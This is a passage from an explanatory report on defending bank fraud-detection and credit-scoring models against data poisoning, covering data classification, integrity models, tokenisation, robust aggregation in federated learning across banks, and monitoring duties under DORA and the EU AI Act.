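The advice on selecting data is still useful against poisoning. FS-ISAC advises firms to approve each use of a dataset separately. Suppose a bank approves its call recordings for training a model that summarises complaints. A customer who exaggerates their income on the phone does little harm to that model. If the bank later uses the same recordings to train a credit model, customers gain by exaggerating, so the steward needs to review the data again.

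Customers may also ask a firm to erase their data, and the firm then has to find every copy. This is difficult in free text unless staff have tagged each document with the customer's name. The same tags would help a bank remove a dishonest customer's documents from a training set.

FS-ISAC recommends separating training data by use, reviewing permissions regularly and withdrawing them when a team has finished with a dataset. It also recommends that only prompt engineers and administrators be able to change a model's standing instructions. For datasets, however, the guide mostly treats access as a single permission, without separating reading from editing. An analyst who only needs to read the fraud labels should not be able to edit them.

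### How software finds sensitive data

FS-ISAC lets each firm choose its classification levels. A common scheme has four: public (advertised interest rates), internal (staff handbooks), confidential (customers' balances) and restricted (full card numbers). A large bank has too many tables to label by hand, so software scans them.

The simplest scanners look for patterns, such as 16 digits in a row. Order numbers can fit this pattern too, so the software also applies the Luhn check, a piece of arithmetic that card issuers build into their numbers to catch typing errors. For the made-up number 1234 5678 9012 3452, it works like this:

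1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. In this number, these are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 and 5, which become 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 2, 6 and 10.
2. Subtract 9 from every result above 9. This leaves 2, 6, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 and 1, which add up to 32.
3. Add the other digits: 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 0 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 28.
4. The total is 60. The number passes because 60 is divisible by 10.

If someone types 9 instead of 8, the total becomes 61 and the number fails.

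One in ten random numbers also passes the check. In a column of 10,000 order numbers, about 1,000 would pass, compared with nearly all the numbers in a column of real card numbers. Software can therefore judge a whole column more reliably than a single number in an email. The check does not protect against poisoning, because anyone can work out a last digit that makes a false number pass.

Names have no fixed pattern. In "Mr Rose asked for a grace period", a scanner that uses a list of first names would flag both "Rose" and "grace". A language model trained to find names also uses the surrounding words, and should flag only "Rose". Such models still miss some names. If 50,000 customer messages contain 100,000 names and the model finds 95%, 5,000 remain.

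### Labels on joined tables and trained models

When staff join two tables, the result should take the higher of the two labels. For example, joining a public company register to confidential account balances produces a confidential table. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, describes an early version of this rule called the "high-water mark", which sets a program's secrecy level to match the most secret data it has read.

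A table made by joining two others sometimes needs a higher sensitivity label than either original. FS-ISAC warns of a "toxic combination", in which items that are harmless separately become sensitive together. Software can automatically give the joined table the higher of the two original labels, but a person has to decide whether that label is high enough.

A model trained on restricted data should initially be classified as restricted too, because models can memorise parts of their training data and reveal them later. FS-ISAC advises firms not to train a model on sensitive data that the model's intended users have no right to see.

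This rule would put most of a bank's models in the top class if it were applied without exceptions. A bank could keep a fraud model's weights restricted but let more staff see its scores, after testing how much the scores reveal. The legal status of such outputs is not always clear. Crisanto and colleagues note that it remains an open question whether the default risk a model assigns to a borrower counts as new personal data.

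### Harm from a leak and harm from a change

These labels grade data by the harm a leak would cause, but the danger of poisoning depends on what could happen if someone altered the data. Governments publish sanctions lists, so a bank would label its copy "public" and might protect it less than its other data. If someone deletes a name from that copy, the bank may send money to a person it is legally barred from paying. If the bank also uses the list to label examples for a name-matching model, the deletion poisons the model as well.

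| Data | Harm if it leaks | Harm if someone alters it |
|---|---|---|
| Public sanctions list | None | High |
| Published share prices used to train a trading model | None | High |
| Fraud labels on past claims | Moderate | High |
| Names and addresses in an old survey that no model uses | High | Low |

A scanner can't fill in the last column, because the text of a sanctions list doesn't show which models depend on it. A bank can get this information from its lineage graph and then protect each dataset at least as well as it protects the most important model that uses it.

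Computer security specialists have long paid more attention to leaks than to tampering. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises a 1987 paper by David Clark and David Wilson, who argued that earlier work had favoured secrecy because of military needs and neglected the integrity that businesses need.

### Biba's rules in a training pipeline

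Kenneth Biba, who wrote the 1977 MITRE report, had already proposed a second label, for integrity. His example was a database of transport routes that many ordinary programs read but that military planners would depend on in an emergency. Everyone should be able to read it but almost nobody should be able to change it, and a single secrecy label can't express both. Biba therefore gave each dataset an integrity level based on how much damage sabotaging it would do, and he gave each program a level too.

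In the strict version of his model, a program *p* may read data *d* only if *i*(*d*) ≥ *i*(*p*), and may change it only if *i*(*d*) ≤ *i*(*p*), where *i* is the integrity level. If a program reads *d*₁ and writes *d*₂, it follows that

*i*(*d*₂) ≤ *i*(*p*) ≤ *i*(*d*₁).

The same holds for every later step, so information can never rise above the level where it started. A false record in a low-level file can't affect a high-level model, however many programs handle the data in between. *Multilevel Security*, a textbook chapter, gives the commercial example of phone companies, which want their billing systems to monitor the switching system without affecting it.

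Suppose a bank assigns level 1 to payments as customers make them, level 2 to payments that have passed automatic checks, and level 3 to confirmed records and the fraud model itself. The training program needs level 3 to write the model, so under the strict rule it can't read new payments. MITRE acknowledges that the strict rule makes much data unreadable and describes several alternatives.

| Policy | When the level-3 training program tries to read level-1 payments | Consequence for the bank |
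|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | The system refuses | The model learns only from confirmed records |
| Low-water mark | The program reads them and drops to level 1 | It can no longer write the level-3 model |
| Ring | The program reads them and stays at level 3 | The bank relies on the program's own checks |
| Audit only | The program reads them, and the system marks the model as level 1 | Nothing is blocked, but staff can see the lowest level used |

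A bank could apply the strict rule everywhere except in one small checking program, which would be allowed to read level-1 payments and promote them to level 3. That program would then need the closest scrutiny. If it promotes every payment that nobody has disputed after a month, it will also promote undisputed frauds like those in the Milan simulation. Promoting only payments that a cardholder has confirmed would leave the model with far fewer records to learn from.

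The audit policy is cheaper, but nearly every fraud model would end up at level 1. The bank would learn more by recording what share of the training data came from each level.

The secrecy and integrity labels have to be independent. Secrecy rules are the reverse of integrity rules, so a program may read data at or below its own secrecy level and write only at or above it. Ray (2018) notes in lecture slides that if a single label serves both purposes, no information can flow between levels. With two labels, a joined table takes the higher secrecy level and the lower integrity level of its sources. For example, joining a public sanctions list at integrity level 3 to confidential, customer-typed names at integrity level 1 produces a confidential table at integrity level 1.

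Biba's rules still require trusting people. Purdue University's lecture notes *Integrity* explain that a person must read a secret before leaking it, but anyone with permission to write can introduce false data without reading anything. MITRE assumed that a person trusted with secrets was unlikely to sabotage data. That seems doubtful in insurance, where a claims handler might never reveal a customer's file but still mark a friend's false claim as honest.

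Clark and Wilson proposed dividing duties between people, allowing changes only through approved procedures and keeping an audit trail. University of Texas at Austin's *The Clark-Wilson Model* illustrates the consistency they wanted with the example of a bank, where the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals must equal the closing balance. An insurer could check its fraud labels the same way. If it starts the month with 300 labels, adds 12 and approves two reversals, it should end with 310. A count of 295 would mean that 15 labels had disappeared without approval. Like a log of label changes, this check misses labels that were false from the start.

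### Masking against inspection

Removing personal details protects customers, but it can remove the evidence of poisoning. For example, a lender that deletes account numbers before training can't use that data to find out that thirty dishonest brokers share a bank account.

The card industry's PCI Security Standards Council distinguishes masking from truncation. Masking hides digits on a screen but keeps the full number in storage, while truncation permanently removes digits. AWS's *Mask PAN when displayed* advises showing at most the first six and last four digits. Suppose a bank truncates the card numbers in its training data to those ten digits and has issued 5 million cards that begin with the same six. On average, 500 cards would share each four-digit ending, so forty false payments from one card would be mixed with the payments of 499 others.

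FS-ISAC suggests differential privacy, a family of methods that use random noise to conceal individual details. If a lender adds noise to the records themselves, a falsified debt figure also becomes harder to recognise. Adding noise during training leaves the records intact and may reduce the influence of any single false one.

Tokenisation avoids much of the conflict. The bank replaces each card number with a random code, the token, and keeps the list of matches in a separate, closely guarded system. AWS recommends this so that other programs never handle the full number. As long as each card keeps the same token, investigators can count its payments, compare them with other cards' payments and retrain the model without the card's payments. But they can no longer see patterns in the card numbers themselves, such as consecutive numbers on twenty accounts that someone opened together.

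An ordinary hash of the card number is a poor substitute for a token. If an intruder knows the first six and last four digits, there are a million possibilities for the other six, and the Luhn check reduces them to 100,000. A computer can hash them all almost instantly and find the match.

A bank can also keep the original records in a separate investigation copy. Named investigators could read it for a limited time, with a colleague's approval, but not change it. The closest parallel in EU law is a rule about testing software. Its technical standards for financial firms let systems outside live operation store only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised versions of live data. Firms may make an exception for a specific test if it is brief, the responsible department approves it and the risk managers know about it. The exception doesn't mention investigations of poisoned data, so a bank would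 need legal advice before relying on it. Keeping an investigation copy also creates another place from which the data could be stolen.

### What the rules require

Those technical standards supplement the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a European Union law that has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. DORA requires firms to identify, classify and document their information assets and to review the classification at least once a year. Firms must base their encryption on the results. The standards also require firms to consider how a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would affect their business. Neither text prescribes particular classification levels, but a bank that graded its sanctions list by confidentiality alone would not meet this requirement.

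The US Safeguards Rule, the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2002), covers mortgage lenders, payday lenders and other financial firms that no other regulator supervises under the same law. These firms must manage their data according to its importance to the business, assess the risk that someone might alter customer information, and watch for tampering by authorised users. The rule sets no classification levels. Its main protections cover non-public customer information, so they don't extend to a public sanctions list.

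The Safeguards Rule also requires firms to dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless they have a legal duty or legitimate business need to keep it. A lender could argue that it needs old loan files to check its training data, but it should document that reason before the deadline.

Card companies and banks also impose the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, by contract. It requires firms to classify media that hold card data by the sensitivity of the data, a requirement reproduced in WithPCI's *All media with cardholder data is classified in accordance with the sensitivity*. The stated concern is that staff may not properly protect media that nobody has marked as confidential. Firms must also confirm each year where they hold card data and how it moves between systems.

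The PCI Data Security Standard applies to fraud-monitoring systems that handle card data, and to connected systems that could affect the data's security. The PCI Security Standards Council encourages firms to keep card data in as few places as possible, which reduces the cost of compliance, so banks have a good reason to remove card numbers from training tables. If they replace each number with a consistent token instead of deleting it, they can still trace a group of false payments to one card.

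## A fraud model trained jointly by several banks

The rules that keep customers' data inside a bank also stop banks from learning about fraud at other banks. A gang can spread its transfers over a dozen banks so that each bank sees too few of them to learn the pattern. Federated learning lets the banks train one model together without handing over any records. But whoever runs the joint model never sees the training data, and most defences against poisoning depend on seeing it.

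### Swift's trials

Swift is a cooperative whose network carries payment messages between more than 11,500 financial institutions. Swift's *Harnessing AI in the fight against payments fraud* (2024) announced a trial with ten of them, including Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Standard Bank. By September 2025, 13 were taking part, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo.

The banks trained a joint model on ten million artificial transactions. According to Swift (2025), the model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. In its announcement, Swift gave no recall or false positive rate, so the doubling could mean a rise from 20% to 40% of frauds or from 45% to 90%. Swift also mentioned no test with a hostile bank. It planned to recruit more banks and then run a second phase on real transactions, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have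 published any results from that phase.

Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024), in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech*, describe how the training works:

1. Swift sends each bank a copy of its model.
2. Each bank trains its copy on its own transactions.
3. The bank sends back an update, which contains the changes that training made to the model's parameters. The transactions stay at the bank.
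4. Swift's server combines the updates into a new joint model and sends it to the banks.

The banks usually repeat these steps for many rounds. In the simplest method, the server takes a weighted average. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), a paper on joint detection of money laundering, writes this as

θ = Σ *w*ᵢθᵢ,

where θᵢ stands for the parameters from bank *i* and *w*ᵢ is that bank's weight. The weights are often proportional to the number of records each bank holds. If the banks report those numbers themselves, a dishonest one can gain influence by exaggerating.

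The server can check only the updates, not the data behind them. Swift can't hash the records, trace them to a merchant, filter them or ask a second investigator to review the labels. A bank's signature on an update doesn't help if the bank unknowingly trained on false records.

### Trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose five banks with equal weights each send a change to one parameter. Four send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the fifth, which is hostile or has a faulty system, sends −10. The plain mean is −1.2, so a single bank has reversed the direction of the change.

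A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Without 1.1 and −10, the mean is 0.97. Whatever the fifth bank sends, the result stays between 0.97 and 1.03. But the server has to guess in advance how many banks might be hostile. If the bank that sent 1.1 had sent −10 instead, there would be two values of −10, and dropping one value from each end would leave a mean of −2.7.

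Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters, and looks for the one with the closest neighbours. Nayak (2024), in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, gives the score of bank *i*'s update *g*ᵢ as

score(*i*) = Σ ‖*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ‖²,

summed over the *K* − *f* − 2 updates closest to *g*ᵢ, where *K* is the number of banks and *f* the number that may be hostile. With five banks and one possible attacker, each update is compared with its two nearest neighbours. The two banks that sent 1.0 score 0.01, those that sent 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the one that sent −10 scores about 240. Krum adopts the update with the lowest score, here 1.0, and ignores the rest. This wastes the other banks' training, so a variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates, as *SoK* (2025), a comparison of such defences, explains.

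A gentler option is clipping, which shrinks any update larger than a limit *C* down to that limit:

clipped *g* = *g* × min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖).

With a limit of 2, the −10 becomes −2 and the mean is 0.4. The hostile bank still does some damage, but the change goes in the right direction.

### A new fraud that only one bank has seen

These rules can also discard the most useful update of the round. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025) describes how, when one bank strengthens its controls, criminals in the UK move to providers with weaker ones, often smaller banks or fintech companies. A new kind of fraud may therefore appear at one bank first.

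Suppose detecting the new fraud depends on a parameter that hardly matters for detecting older frauds. Four banks send 0, 0, 0.1 and −0.1 for this parameter, and the bank that has seen the new fraud sends 3. The table compares this case with the earlier one.

| Rule | A hostile bank sends −10, the others about 1 | An honest bank sends 3, the others about 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −1.2 | 0.6 |
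| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0 |
| Clipping at 2, then plain mean | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The trimmed mean and Krum remove the honest bank's discovery for the same reason they remove the attack. Clipping is the only rule here that keeps a useful part of the honest signal in both cases. If a second bank encounters the fraud and sends 3 instead of 0.1, the trimmed mean jumps to 1.0. Trimming would therefore delay the model's learning about the fraud until a second bank has lost money, although early warning is one of the main reasons for banks to train a model jointly.

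Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, show how much banks can gain by training a fraud model together. The team, which included staff of J.P. Morgan, BNY and Royal Bank of Canada, simulated five banks, each with 200,000 artificial payments and a different mix of frauds. Models trained at a single bank had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.643. The joint model reached 0.903, close to the 0.925 of a model trained on all the data in one place. The researchers attribute most of the gain to the joint model's ability to detect kinds of fraud that were missing from a bank's own training data. It scored above 0.94 on some of these.

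However, the researchers combined the updates by plain averaging and assumed that every bank was honest. They did not test how much of the gain would remain if they used a trimmed mean instead. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, a survey, reports that defences such as Krum and the trimmed mean work less well when honest participants have different kinds of data, and such differences made the joint model so useful here.

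### Tests with hostile participants

Nayak simulated an attack on a task meant to resemble fraud detection. The simulation had 20 participants and 12,000 artificial records, about 30% of which represented fraud. Five of the participants were hostile, and each reversed and doubled its update before sending it.

| Set-up | Accuracy | F1 score for the fraud class |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain mean | 84.1% | 0.722 |
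| Attack, plain mean | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Attack, trimmed mean | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Attack, trimmed mean with privacy noise | 65.1% | 0.119 |

Under attack, the plain mean produced a model that found almost no fraud. Its accuracy was 67.7%, below the roughly 70% that a model would get by calling every record legitimate. The trimmed mean, which dropped the six highest and six lowest of the 20 values for each parameter, restored roughly half of the original F1 score. Without an attack, its accuracy was close to the plain mean's, but Nayak gives no F1 score for that case. It's unclear, then, how much of the remaining loss in F1 came from the hostile participants and how much from discarding honest values.

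Adding noise to hide each participant's contribution undid most of the benefit, because it scatters the honest updates and makes the malicious ones harder to pick out. Privacy noise did much less harm in the tests by Roth and colleagues, where every participant was honest. It lowered the F1 score from 0.920 to 0.879 at a moderate privacy setting and to 0.791 at a strict one.

In Nayak's simulation, taking the plain mean of participants' updates worked when fewer than about 20% of participants were hostile, but accuracy fell to 32% when 35% were. The reason may be that the hostile updates outweighed the honest ones. If every honest update were 1, every hostile one would be −2. With five hostile participants out of 20, the mean is 0.25, so the model learns slowly. With seven, or 35%, the mean is −0.05, which moves the model in the wrong direction.

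A quarter of Swift's 13 institutions would be about three hostile banks, which seems a lot for a group of known, supervised firms. One seems more plausible. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests a motive. A bank could plant a backdoor that makes its rivals' loan models reject good applicants who have a certain number of mortgage accounts, and then win those customers itself. *CRFL* (2021) tests a defence against a similar backdoor on 1.8 million Lending Club loans, with each US state as a participant and one hostile participant by default.

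Zhou and colleagues report that their own defence resisted backdoors in loan models better than the methods they compared it with. It combines several steps, including clipping and a form of median. It also gives less weight to participants whose updates are very similar, on the theory that attackers share a goal. Krum does nearly the opposite, selecting the update with the closest neighbours. Two honest banks with similar customers could therefore lose influence under Zhou's defence but be more likely to have an update selected by Krum.

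### Updates that resemble honest ones

An attacker doesn't need to send a value as conspicuous as −10. In the five-bank example, if the fifth bank sends 0.9, the trimmed mean falls to 0.97, just as it would with −10, but the update looks normal. A single shift is tiny, and honest banks partly correct it when they next train. But in their survey of financial AI, Zeng and colleagues list attacks on jointly trained credit and fraud models in which the attacker pushes the model in the same direction round after round, or imitates the statistics of honest updates.

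Flipped labels are also hard to spot, because a bank whose records contain them trains in the normal way. *AntiFLipper* (2025) notes that the resulting updates can be of ordinary size, so clipping leaves them unchanged. The attacker may also be outside the group. If a gang runs accounts at most of the member banks and nobody disputes its transfers, those banks will unknowingly train on similar false records. Their updates would then be similar, and a trimmed mean or Krum would probably keep the poison because most of the updates contain it. The experiments described above simulate hostile participants, so they don't cover this case.

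### When the server sees only the total

A bank's updates can reveal details of its transactions, so banks may want to hide their updates from the server too. The design that Dave and Santhanagopalan describe uses secure aggregation, which lets the server compute the average without learning what each bank contributed. One way to do this is to mask each update with a secret random number. Suppose banks A and B agree on 57. A adds it to its update of 0.9 and sends 57.9, while B subtracts it from its update of 1.0 and sends −56. The server can't work out either update from these numbers, but their sum is still 1.9.

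This blocks the defences above. A server that can read only the sum of five updates, −6, has no individual values to trim or compare. It can't clip them either, so each bank has to clip its own update, and a hostile bank can skip that step.

Panth and Nigam (2026), in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, divided 284,807 real card payments, including 492 frauds, among ten simulated banks. The joint model caught 91.2% of frauds, compared with an average of 68% for the banks' own models. To make masked updates verifiable, each bank sends a short tag computed from its masked update and a random challenge that it learns only after committing to the update. If someone alters the update afterwards, the tag will almost certainly not match. But Panth and Nigam acknowledge that a bank that trains on poisoned records and computes its tag correctly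 will pass. They propose applying rules such as the trimmed mean to the decrypted total, but these rules would not work on a single sum. The server could instead compare the totals of small groups of banks, but dropping a suspicious group would also drop its honest members.

Swift's design allows another approach because it runs the server inside a secure enclave, hardware that isolates a program and its data. If the banks sent their updates to the enclave without masks, a program there could trim the updates without revealing them to Swift's staff. The banks would have to trust the enclave to keep their updates private.

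### What the banks can do

A shared trusted dataset would let the server judge updates by their results instead of their size. *SoK* describes a method called FLTrust, in which the server trains its own model on a small clean dataset and uses it to decide how much to trust the banks' models. Such a dataset may not represent every bank's customers, and it will lack any fraud that only one bank has seen. The affected bank could contribute a few checked or artificial examples of the new fraud to fill that gap. The server could then test whether the unusual update improves detection, though none of the experiments above tried this.

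A trusted set also works better against crude attacks than subtle ones. *BRFID* (2026) reports a test of a network intrusion detection system with three participants. When one participant flipped 60% of its labels, its own model's accuracy fell by 15.6 percentage points. The paper suggests that a server with a shared test set could flag a participant that had flipped about 40% or more of its labels. A bank with only a few dozen false labels would be hard to detect this way.

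If the server has no suitable data, each bank can test the others' updates on its own records, as *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes. The server first blends several updates into each test model, so that no tester can reconstruct another participant's data. The testers measure the effect on each class separately, which matters because fraud cases are rare and barely affect an overall score. Hostile testers can send false reports, so the server also filters out suspicious results.

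Banks can still use the ordinary defences on their own premises. Before every round, each could run agreed integrity checks, filters and label reviews, then send Swift a signed statement of the results with a hash of the training data. An auditor who visits later could use the hash to confirm that the data has not changed. But the statement is only as reliable as the bank. *AntiFLipper* finds that a check based on participants' own reports becomes less reliable when attackers falsify their reports and the participants' labels are distributed very unevenly.

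A contract can penalize banks for making false statements. Kabir and colleagues assume an attacker who creates many fake participants, but Swift's members are known institutions that the group can audit, sue or expel. The contract could require each bank to report poisoned records promptly and to keep signed copies of its updates. Without those copies, secure aggregation would prevent anyone from later proving which bank had sent a harmful update. The group would also need to keep old versions of the joint model, because expelling a bank doesn't undo its effect on the parameters.

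The group should also limit any one member's influence, for example by capping its weight and clipping its updates. Staff could ask a bank about an unusually large update before the server discards it. Each bank can test a new joint model on its own trusted set and keep the previous version if the results are worse, although a model with a backdoor would probably pass that test.

Where the law allows it, banks can avoid the problem by pooling their records. PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026) reports that five banks in Singapore have begun to pool transaction data to identify scams. A pool creates a larger target for thieves and exposes more customer data to its operator. But it also lets the operator check labels, trace records to their source and look for accounts that one gang holds at several banks.

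## Monitoring a credit scoring model under the EU AI Act

A lender that trains its own model can inspect all the training data, whereas a bank that trains a model jointly with others can inspect only its own records. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act of 2024 will require many lenders that train their own models to keep checking both the data and the model. The Act places most of its duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk.

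The lender in this section offers personal loans, receives 6,000 applications a month and retrains its model on the first of every month.

### Why credit scoring is high-risk and fraud detection is not

The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, shows that the list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but not systems that detect financial fraud. According to the Act's preamble, a credit score can decide whether someone gets a loan, a home or a phone contract, and a model can repeat old patterns of discrimination. The preamble gives no comparable reason for leaving out fraud detection. Perhaps legislators thought a blocked payment usually does less lasting harm than a refused loan.

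The European Commission's draft guidelines on these categories define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe under a contract, according to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The rule covers only natural persons, so a model that scores companies falls outside it.

The Act therefore sorts models by the harm they can do to people, not by how easy they are to poison. The fraud detectors described earlier learn from labels that customers can influence, and some retrain every night. They are probably easier to poison than a credit model, yet the Act's rule on data poisoning doesn't apply to them. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience, still requires banks to protect them.

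### When the duties start

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in the same annex, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

If the lender puts its model into service before that date, it has to comply only once it makes significant changes to the design. The amending regulation leaves unclear whether monthly retraining is such a change. Running the same algorithm on the same columns with newer loans probably isn't, so a lender could retrain an old model on new data for years without having to comply. Replacing one model with 250 voting models, to limit the influence of any false record, looks much more like a new design, so a lender might put off this useful defence.

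### What the Act requires

The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires the lender's data practices to cover where the data came from, why it was first collected, how staff labelled and cleaned it, and what they assume it measures. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A false "repaid" label is an error whoever caused it, so a lender that checks carefully for errors should find some poisoned records too. But the data must also stay representative, which limits how aggressively the lender can filter it. Some of the loan filters described earlier discarded a third or more of the genuine records, and a lender that used one would have to check which kinds of borrower it had removed.

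Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help staff identify risks, recognise substantial modifications and monitor the system after release. The Act doesn't prescribe the fields for a credit model. To trace poisoning, the lender would want to log the model version, the applicant's data as the model received it, the score, the decision and the time, along with a hash of the data used to train that version. It would also need a separate log of label changes, because Article 12 covers events in the running system, and someone can edit a label in the training database without touching that system.

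The Act requires firms to keep logs for at least six months and lets financial firms store them with the records that financial law already requires. Six months is too short for investigating poisoned loan data, since a lender may need a year or more to learn whether a loan has defaulted.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components. It also requires developers to reduce harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. The lender's model has such a loop because it learns only from applicants whom earlier versions approved.

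The same article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses in the system. An intruder fits that description, but a dishonest broker is authorised to submit loans, and an employee is not a third party. A lender might argue that the requirement covers neither of them, but this argument looks weak because the sentence on data poisoning contains no such limit. No court has yet ruled on the question.

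Article 15 does not set a maximum poisoning rate or a test that the model must pass. Technical standards are supposed to supply some of that detail, and the postponement happened partly because they were late.

*Article 72* requires the provider, usually the firm that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life after release and to follow a written monitoring plan. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties start. *Recital 155* describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn after release.

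The amendments did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 72, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It can have little effect yet, because the rules that classify a credit model as high-risk and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check both start in December 2027.

The lender in this example built its own model, so it has the duties of both provider and user. If it had bought the model, the vendor would have most of those duties. The Act also requires providers to have written agreements with firms that supply models, tools or services for a high-risk system. These agreements must cover the information and technical access the provider needs. The Act makes breaches of this rule punishable by fines, which could help a lender whose supplier would otherwise refuse to answer questions. However, the rule doesn't mention data suppliers such as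 credit bureaus.

### How the Act fits with bank rules

EU capital rules already require banks that calculate capital with their own models to compare predicted default rates with actual ones at least once a year, and BCBS 239 calls on large banks to trace the data behind their risk figures. Article 72 of the AI Act lets financial firms build the monitoring it requires into these existing systems if the result protects people equally well. Financial supervisors will normally enforce the Act for banks' credit models.

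Capital rules protect the bank from lending to people who don't repay, but the Act also protects applicants, including good borrowers whom a model wrongly rejects. If a rival poisoned the lender's data so that its model turned away good customers, the default rate among approved loans might fall. A lender that monitors only defaults would miss the attack, so it may need to add tests to its existing system to satisfy the Act.

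### Rules in the United States, Britain and Singapore

SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the OCC in 2011, was the main American guidance on model risk until April 2026, when the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It covers conventional credit models but excludes generative AI and AI agents.

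Two recommendations in the Federal Reserve's new guidance would help against poisoning. "Outcomes analysis" compares a model's predictions with what happened, and "ongoing monitoring" checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. The Federal Reserve also warns that several models can fail together if they rely on the same data, as they would if a credit bureau sent a bad file. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new guidance lets the bank decide how often.

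In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, published principles for model risk in 2023 that apply to banks permitted to calculate capital with their own models. Under the principles, these banks should validate models independently, monitor their performance, and restrict or adjust those that perform poorly. The Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed banks' handling of AI models in 2024 and published the good practices it found. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines for all financial firms that would also cover generative AI and AI agents.

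Crisanto and colleagues see early signs that financial authorities' expectations about AI data are converging. Those expectations still differ a great deal in legal force. A lender that ignores Article 15 after December 2027 can be fined, whereas an American bank that ignores the new guidance breaks no rule.

### Checks on incoming data

Each month, before retraining, the lender's staff can check that the new data is complete, that its values are possible, and that no broker has suddenly sent far more loans than usual. They can also measure whether the mix of applicants has changed. Lenders commonly use the population stability index for this. They divide a score, or a column such as income, into bands and calculate

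index = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*),

where *e* is a band's earlier share of applicants and *a* is its present share. By convention, a result below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. These limits are rules of thumb.

Suppose there are only two score bands, and the upper band grows from 50% to 60% of applicants. The index is 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) − 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.04, which is too low to trigger an alarm. The table continues this trend.

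| Month | Share in the upper band | Index against the previous month | Index against January |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | – | – |
| February | 60% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| March | 70% | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| April | 80% | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| May | 90% | 0.08 | 0.88 |

A lender that compares each month with the previous month would never get an alarm, even as the upper band grew from half of all applicants to nine-tenths. A lender that keeps January as its baseline would get an alarm in March.

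The monthly comparison fails because the index is roughly proportional to the square of the change. For small changes it is close to Σ (*a* − *e*)²/*e*, so an attacker who spreads the same total change evenly over twice as many months cuts each monthly reading to about a quarter.

With a fixed baseline, the index may stay above 0.1 permanently if the lender starts doing business in another region, and staff will learn to ignore it. It therefore makes sense to calculate the index both ways. When a legitimate change makes the old baseline useless, a named person can approve a new one and record the reason, and the lender can keep the old one for comparison.

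Small groups cause false alarms. If nothing has changed, chance produces an average index of about (*k* − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *k* is the number of bands and *n* and *m* are the numbers of applicants in the two periods. With ten bands and 6,000 applicants in each month, the average is 0.003. For a broker who sends only 60 applicants a month, compared with a baseline of 6,000, the average is 0.15, so the usual alarm would go off in most months. Using two bands instead of ten lowers the broker's average to 0.02.

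The index also barely changes under a small targeted attack. The attacker in the lineage section changed the model's decisions by adding 300 invented loans to 1,000 genuine ones of the same kind. In a training set of 50,000 loans, the additions raise the group's share from 2% to 2.6% and give an index of about 0.0015, even against a fixed baseline. If the attacker only flips labels, no input column changes and the index is zero.

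The lender therefore needs to track labels too. The invented loans lowered the group's default rate from 12% to 9.2%, a drop that would rarely happen by chance in a group of 1,000. Staff would notice the drop only if they calculated that group's default rate separately.

### Testing each new model on the same loans

A change in monthly scores can come from a change in the applicants or in the model. The lender can isolate the model's effect by running each new version on a fixed, trusted set of past loans.

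Suppose the trusted set holds 5,000 loans, including 200 to self-employed borrowers, of whom 24 defaulted. The current model would reject 18 of those 24. The new model would approve ten of those 18 and reject one of the other six, so it would reject nine in total. Recall for defaults in this group would fall from 75% to 37.5%. If the two models agree on every other loan, the new one would make nine more errors in 5,000 loans, and overall accuracy would fall by only 0.18 percentage points.

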